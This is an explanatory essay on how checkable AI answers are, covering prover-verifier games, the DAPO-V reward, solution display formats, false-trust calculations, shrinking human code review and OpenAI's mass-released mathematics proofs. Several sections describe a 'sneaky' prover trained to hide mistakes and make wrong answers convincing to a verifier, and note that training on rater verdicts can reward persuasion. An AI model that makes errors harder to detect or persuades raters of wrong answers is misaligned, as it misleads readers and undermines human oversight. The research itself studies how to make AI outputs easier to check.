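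This is the strongest evidence that training against a model can help people, because the human raters took no part in the training. But the main result is people's overall accuracy, which doesn't show separately how many errors they caught. The researchers also asked people to judge the solution, not just its final answer, so the figures aren't directly comparable with v_bal.

People became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds, although this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers say may be flawed. Similarly, GPT-4's ratings show that each wrong solution still contained at least one very weak passage, but the rest became sounder. The game therefore also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest using this model to train better critics.

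The verifier must also be neither too weak nor too strong. When it used only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. When it was as large as the prover, the prover was accurate, but people found its solutions hard to follow. The researchers caution that they may not have found the best settings for either size. Still, the results suggest that a developer can't use the strongest available verifier and expect its scores to match human readers' preferences.

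### Solving first and explaining afterwards

The game also reduced accuracy, an effect called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* reports that the prover trained with the game reached about 60% accuracy on the grade-school test, compared with 80% for the prover trained only to be correct.

Kirchner and colleagues think their experiment may overstate the loss of accuracy. Their prover used the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. Working out an answer may require false starts and shorthand that a clear explanation should leave out, so rewarding clarity may have limited the prover's ability to solve problems. The helpful and sneaky roles also shared one set of parameters, and the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because training for the sneaky role interfered with it.

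The decoupled game first trains one model, a solver based on Meta's Llama 2 7B, only to produce correct answers. It then trains a second model, a translator built from the same base model, to rewrite the solver's work so that a smaller verifier can check it. The faithful version of the translator must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky version is given the correct answer and trained to make a different one convincing, so that the verifier again learns to recognise misleading solutions.

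On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. On a separate test set, the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The researchers' version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3% accuracy. By this measure, the decoupled game almost eliminated the legibility tax, but that result is almost guaranteed when the translator is designed to copy the solver's answer.

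The comparison also doesn't show that separating the two jobs made the difference. The ordinary prover had to write its checkable solution without any private working beforehand, and the researchers acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the tax. A fairer comparison would let a single model reason privately before writing a solution for the verifier.

It is also unclear whether the translated solutions are easier to check, because no people judged them. The researchers observe that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but one printed example shows that such a solution can still be hard to check. The problem asks how many books a library lent over two days if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The translator's final version gives 42 for yesterday and 3 × 42 = 126 for today, then states the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The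 sneaky version has the same two steps but ends with 126, so a reader has to do the missing addition to tell which answer is right.

A further problem is that when the solver is wrong, the theoretical version of the game requires the faithful translator to write a convincing explanation for the wrong answer. Only a good verifier prevents it from succeeding. The experiment changes the reward to discourage such explanations, but only partly. A rewrite that keeps the wrong answer loses V′, here rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, if the verifier finds it more convincing than average, and loses 2 if the verifier finds it less convincing than average. With four rewrites per solution, V′ can't exceed about 1.7, so the more convincing rewrites still lose less.

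### Penalising the mistakes that people miss

Pang and colleagues put people's judgements directly into the reward. DAPO-V, their extension of DAPO, penalises a model more for mistakes on items that the volunteers behind their dataset often misjudged. Let C be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a the share of volunteers who judged the item correctly, and m the strength of the penalty. The reward is then

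R = C − m × (1 − a) × (1 − C)

A correct answer always earns a reward of 1. With m at its initial value of 0.5, a wrong answer earns 0 if all five volunteers judged the item correctly, but −0.4 if only one did. The gap in reward between a right and a wrong answer is therefore 1.4 instead of 1 for the item that four volunteers misjudged, and training puts more weight on getting that item right.

The penalty also adjusts during training. The researchers set a limit on the model's average error rate, weighting each item by how often people misjudged it. When the weighted rate is above the limit, m rises, and when it is below, m falls. They estimate the rate before DAPO discards any questions, because the estimate would otherwise leave out those the model always gets wrong.

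DAPO-V improved overall accuracy over ordinary DAPO for all three models, by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points. On the items with elusive errors, the gain was 5.8 to 9.7 points. Scores on four outside benchmarks were also mostly a little higher than under DAPO, with no sign of a legibility tax. A simpler version with a fixed penalty had slightly higher overall accuracy for two of the models, but was less accurate on the elusive items.

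In the human test of image descriptions, people caught 77.2% of the errors when the model had been trained with DAPO-V, compared with 60.0% for DAPO and 70.0% for the original model. They also checked each sentence about 1.3 seconds faster than with DAPO. If each sentence counts as one observation, as before, the gain over DAPO is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The gain over the original model is only 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance.

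The reason for the improvement is less clear. The reward encourages the model to avoid mistakes on difficult details, but not to make its remaining mistakes visible. Avoiding difficult mistakes should leave a larger share of easy-to-spot ones, but this effect seems too small to explain the improvement. By the same rough calculation as for DAPO, elusive items account for about 59% of the model's mistakes after DAPO and 55% after DAPO-V, so people would catch only about 2 percentage points more of the mistakes, not 17.

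People caught a larger share of DAPO-V's errors than of the untrained model's. The same estimate implies they should have caught a slightly smaller share, since elusive items account for only 48% of the untrained model's mistakes. Descriptions may contain different kinds of mistakes from answers to the dataset's questions, or the training may have changed how the model words its descriptions. The sampled errors may also have been unusually easy to catch.

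DAPO-V needs human judgements on every kind of item it is meant to affect. For example, five people given 20 seconds each can judge whether a hat is a beret. To extend the method to medical or legal answers, researchers would need to know both the correct answer and how often the intended readers get it wrong.

### Why did a new display help people when rewriting didn't help models?

Developers can also change how an answer and its reasoning are displayed without changing their content. Zhou and colleagues gave each student solutions in one of four formats. The first was ordinary text. The second showed the text one step at a time, with coloured highlights. The third turned the steps into lines of simplified program code, and the fourth drew them as a graph, with arrows from each quantity to the results that depend on it. The three interactive formats kept the question and a summary of its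 numbers beside the solution, and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Program code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than ordinary text on both measures, but the differences between them weren't significant. Because nearly all the solutions were wrong, students could have raised the figures in the first column just by being more suspicious. The second column is better evidence, and the graph's 19-point gain there suggests that it helped students find errors.

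The paper reports the same overall test result for accuracy, error location and time, which is almost certainly a mistake for at least two of them. But the separate comparisons with ordinary text have different values, and the gains in identifying the faulty step are large.

These results seem to conflict with the rewriting experiments by Zhu and colleagues, whose structured style also divided solutions into separate steps. The most obvious difference is that those experiments used language models as raters instead of people. A person can lose track of a number, skip a line or forget what the question asked, and a display that keeps the question in view reduces those problems. A language model receives the question and the whole explanation together, so numbering the steps may add little. The structured style could therefore fail with model raters and still help people.

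The interactive displays also helped students compare the solution with the question, which the rewritten explanations didn't do directly. A student who reads only the steps may accept the wrong solution, in which Shawna's age is 3 × 5 = 15. The mistake is easier to see if the question's summary shows that Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and the 5 in the solution is the same colour as her father's ratio.

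It also matters whether errors are planted or occur naturally. Zhou and colleagues used planted errors and marked each incorrect step in the data from which a model built the displays, so every format contained the same mistake. In ordinary use, nobody would know where the error was, and the model building the display might correct it, hide it or add another. Zhu and colleagues had Tulu rewrite models' natural mistakes without marking them, so the rewriting may have removed some evidence of the errors.

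The two studies therefore differ in their readers, their errors and the tools that changed the explanations. To find out which difference matters, researchers could mix solutions containing naturally occurring errors with an equal number of correct ones. People would see the same steps as ordinary text, as a numbered list and as a graph, while model raters would judge the ordinary text and the numbered list.

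## Is a reader worse off with a more accurate model whose errors are harder to catch?

A low catch rate does little harm if there are few errors to catch. For a reader who acts on the answers they accept, what matters is the share of those answers that are wrong, which Palod and colleagues call false trust. With a again for accuracy, e for the catch rate and c for the share of right answers accepted,

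share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − a)(1 − e) / [(1 − a)(1 − e) + a × c]

The trade-off between accuracy and checking is easier to see in the number of wrong answers accepted for each right one:

wrong per right = [(1 − a) / a] × [(1 − e) / c]

Suppose accuracy rises from 80% to 95%. The first bracket falls from 0.25 to 0.053, so the second would have to become almost five times as large to cancel the gain. If the reader used to accept 30% of wrong answers, a lower catch rate alone can't cancel it, because accepting every wrong answer would make the second bracket only 3.3 times as large. So a more accurate model leaves the reader worse off mainly when the gain in accuracy is small or the reader used to catch nearly every error.

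In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, the model's accuracy hardly changed but people accepted far more wrong answers, so they were worse off. In the image study by Pang and colleagues, people may have been better off. The share of errors they missed rose from 30% to 40%, but training also cut the model's mistakes by at least 36%. Since 0.64 × (40 / 30) ≈ 0.85, people would let through about 15% fewer errors than before. This estimate is rough because the catch rates come from image descriptions and the error rates from questions about images.

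### Two worked cases

Zhu and colleagues compared seven models, and their results allow a similar calculation for a small model and a much stronger one. Without the group sizes, the group scores again give only upper and lower limits for the catch rate and for the share of right answers accepted. The last column below is calculated from those limits, and three small language models stand in for readers.

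| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | Catch rate | Right answers accepted | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | OLMo 2 7B | 75.4% | 46.9–72.3% | 88.6–96.2% | 9–16% |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 7.3–26.3% | 95.0–99.1% | 3–4% |
| MMLU | OLMo 2 7B | 56.3% | 47.9–84.4% | 40.5–89.0% | 12–50% |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 83.3% | 5.2–27.5% | 93.2–99.5% | 13–17% |

On GSM8K, DeepSeek-V3 is the safer model, although raters catch few of its errors. The same OLMo model scored differently in the comparison of training stages. Those scores would put its range at 6–15%, which is still above DeepSeek-V3's. If some of DeepSeek-V3's supposed errors are faults in the answer key, DeepSeek-V3's true share is even lower.

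On MMLU the ranges overlap, so the published scores don't show which model is safer. OLMo's figure would reach 50% only if raters had misjudged all its answers when shown them without the justification, and 12% only if they had judged them all correctly. Suppose they judged 85% of bare answers correctly, as in the mathematics study, for both models and for right and wrong answers alike. Then 17% of the answers they accepted from OLMo would be wrong, compared with 13% from DeepSeek-V3. If raters were equally good at judging both models' bare answers, DeepSeek-V3's share would be higher only if they judged more than about 97% correctly. But raters may find one model's bare answers harder to judge than the other's.

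Readers get many more right answers from the stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. Out of 1,000 MMLU questions, they would accept 776 to 829 right answers from it and 228 to 501 from OLMo.

Readers may also accept more wrong answers from the more accurate model. Under the 85% assumption, they would accept 460 right and 92 wrong answers from OLMo, and 821 right and 127 wrong answers from DeepSeek-V3. A reader who drops every question whose answer they reject would therefore get 361 more right answers and 35 more wrong ones from DeepSeek-V3. That reader is better off with DeepSeek-V3 unless acting on a wrong answer does more than about ten times as much harm as a right one does good.

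The comparison changes if the reader works out every rejected question correctly by hand. This reader ends up with 92 mistakes using OLMo and 127 using DeepSeek-V3, but has to redo 448 questions with OLMo and only 52 with DeepSeek-V3. An expert with plenty of time could therefore be safer with the weaker model, but most people would probably not want to redo nearly half the questions themselves.

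### When is checking worth the trouble?

If errors are rare enough, it can be reasonable not to check. A reader who accepted everything DeepSeek-V3 wrote on GSM8K would be wrong 4.1% of the time. Checking as the raters did would reduce that to between 3% and 4%. Out of 1,000 answers, the reader would catch between 3 and 11 errors but reject between 9 and 48 right answers.

Let k be the cost of one check and L the cost of acting on a wrong answer. Ignoring the right answers that a reader rejects by mistake, checking pays when

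(1 − a) × e × L > k

Checking OLMo's answers on GSM8K is worthwhile only if a mistake would be at least six to nine times as bad as having to do the check. For DeepSeek-V3, a mistake would have to be about 90 to 330 times as bad, partly because errors are rarer and partly because a check is less likely to find them. Someone splitting a restaurant bill can reasonably leave the answer unchecked.

Before they stop checking answers, readers need to know that errors are rare on their own kind of question. They can check a sample, but if the model's accuracy is a and an auditor catches a fraction e of its errors, the auditor will find an error rate of only (1 − a) × e. If 10% of the answers are wrong and the auditor catches a fifth of them, the auditor will find that 2% are wrong. A low catch rate can therefore make it look safe to stop checking when it isn't. Tests with known answers avoid this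 problem, but people often consult a model because they don't know the answer.

A low catch rate matters most when a single error would be very harmful. If a mistake is 10,000 times as bad for the reader as having to do a check, the reader should check every answer from DeepSeek-V3, but checking the way the raters did would remove only 7% to 26% of the expected loss. The reader then needs a better way to check, such as an independent calculation or a specialist's opinion.

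How easy errors are to catch also matters when someone is legally or professionally responsible for checking the answer. A pharmacist who approves a dangerous dose can't excuse it by pointing out that the software is right 99% of the time. The pharmacist is responsible for each prescription, so they need an explanation that helps them find the mistake in this one.

When developers use raters' verdicts to train the next model, a false acceptance can affect many more people. The formula for accepted answers then gives the share of approved training examples that are wrong, which would be 13% to 17% for MMLU answers from DeepSeek-V3 and raters like these. The approval formula shows why training on such verdicts can also reward persuasion. A developer with an answer key can remove the wrong examples, but human verdicts are most useful for tasks that have no key.

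Finally, verifiability matters when work takes longer to check than to produce. If a model produces in an hour what takes a person a week to check, people will either delay the work or use some of it unchecked.

### Code that people no longer read

This happened at a software company studied by He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before they merge it. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

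Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

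A clear explanation doesn't help if nobody reads the change. If people catch 60% of the faults in the changes they review, the fall in coverage alone would reduce the share of all faults they catch from 53% to 41%. This estimate assumes that reviewed and unreviewed changes contain the same number of faults on average, and it excludes faults that the automated reviewers catch, which the study didn't measure.

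He and colleagues found no sign that quality had suddenly dropped. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some support for the view that people needn't read every change. But these measures cover a short period, and they depend on someone noticing a fault, so they would also stay flat if faults had become harder to notice. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and later maintenance problems.

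People seem to have taken AI-authored changes seriously when they reviewed them. After the target was announced, these changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. The company set its target in merged pull requests, a count that includes neither this extra time nor the changes that no person reviewed. These results come from only one company, which had unusually generous access to AI tools and where developers chose when to start using them.

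### Hundreds of proofs at once

The gap between producing work and checking it is much wider in research mathematics. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that for research proofs, "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". On 6 October 2026, it published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, whereas experts usually need months or years to review a major result.

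About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that those without a Lean proof could contain errors.

A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others. The three withdrawn belonged to a group without Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the error, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but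 Infobae cites a report that outside experts found it.

Only three of the 722 results have been withdrawn, but nobody knows how many serious errors remain. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to list the problems the model failed to solve, out of roughly 4,000 it attempted. That list would help readers judge how reliable the model is on different kinds of problem and decide which results to check first.

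Experts can check only a small part of such a release. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Melissa Lee of Monash University reported that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

Reviewers can no longer rely much on the quality of the writing to decide where to spend their time. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that polished prose used to signal months of effort, but that one author can now produce more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a review cycle. He proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing. That would remove a misleading cue, but reviewers still have to follow the written argument when a proof hasn't been checked by machine.

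### What a machine check replaces

Readers' ability to catch errors matters least when a machine has checked the result. If Lean accepts a proof, a mathematician doesn't have to search its steps for a sign error. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes an earlier OpenAI release, from August 2026, that covered ten results in 249 pages and came with a formal proof of each. Someone who trusts Lean can concentrate on whether each formal statement expresses the intended claim, which usually takes much less time than following the proof.

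OpenAI also accepted more of the burden of checking in that case. It wrote of the manuscripts and their Lean proofs in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that "we take responsibility for their correctness". Mathematicians who want to build on a result from an October manuscript that lacks a Lean proof have to do more of the checking themselves.

Lean can't establish that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* notes. It also doesn't check the written explanation that accompanies the formal proof. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to a famous problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the written paper, as Hindustan Times'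 *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The result may therefore be sound, but readers can't rely on the Lean check to determine whether the paper's argument is right.
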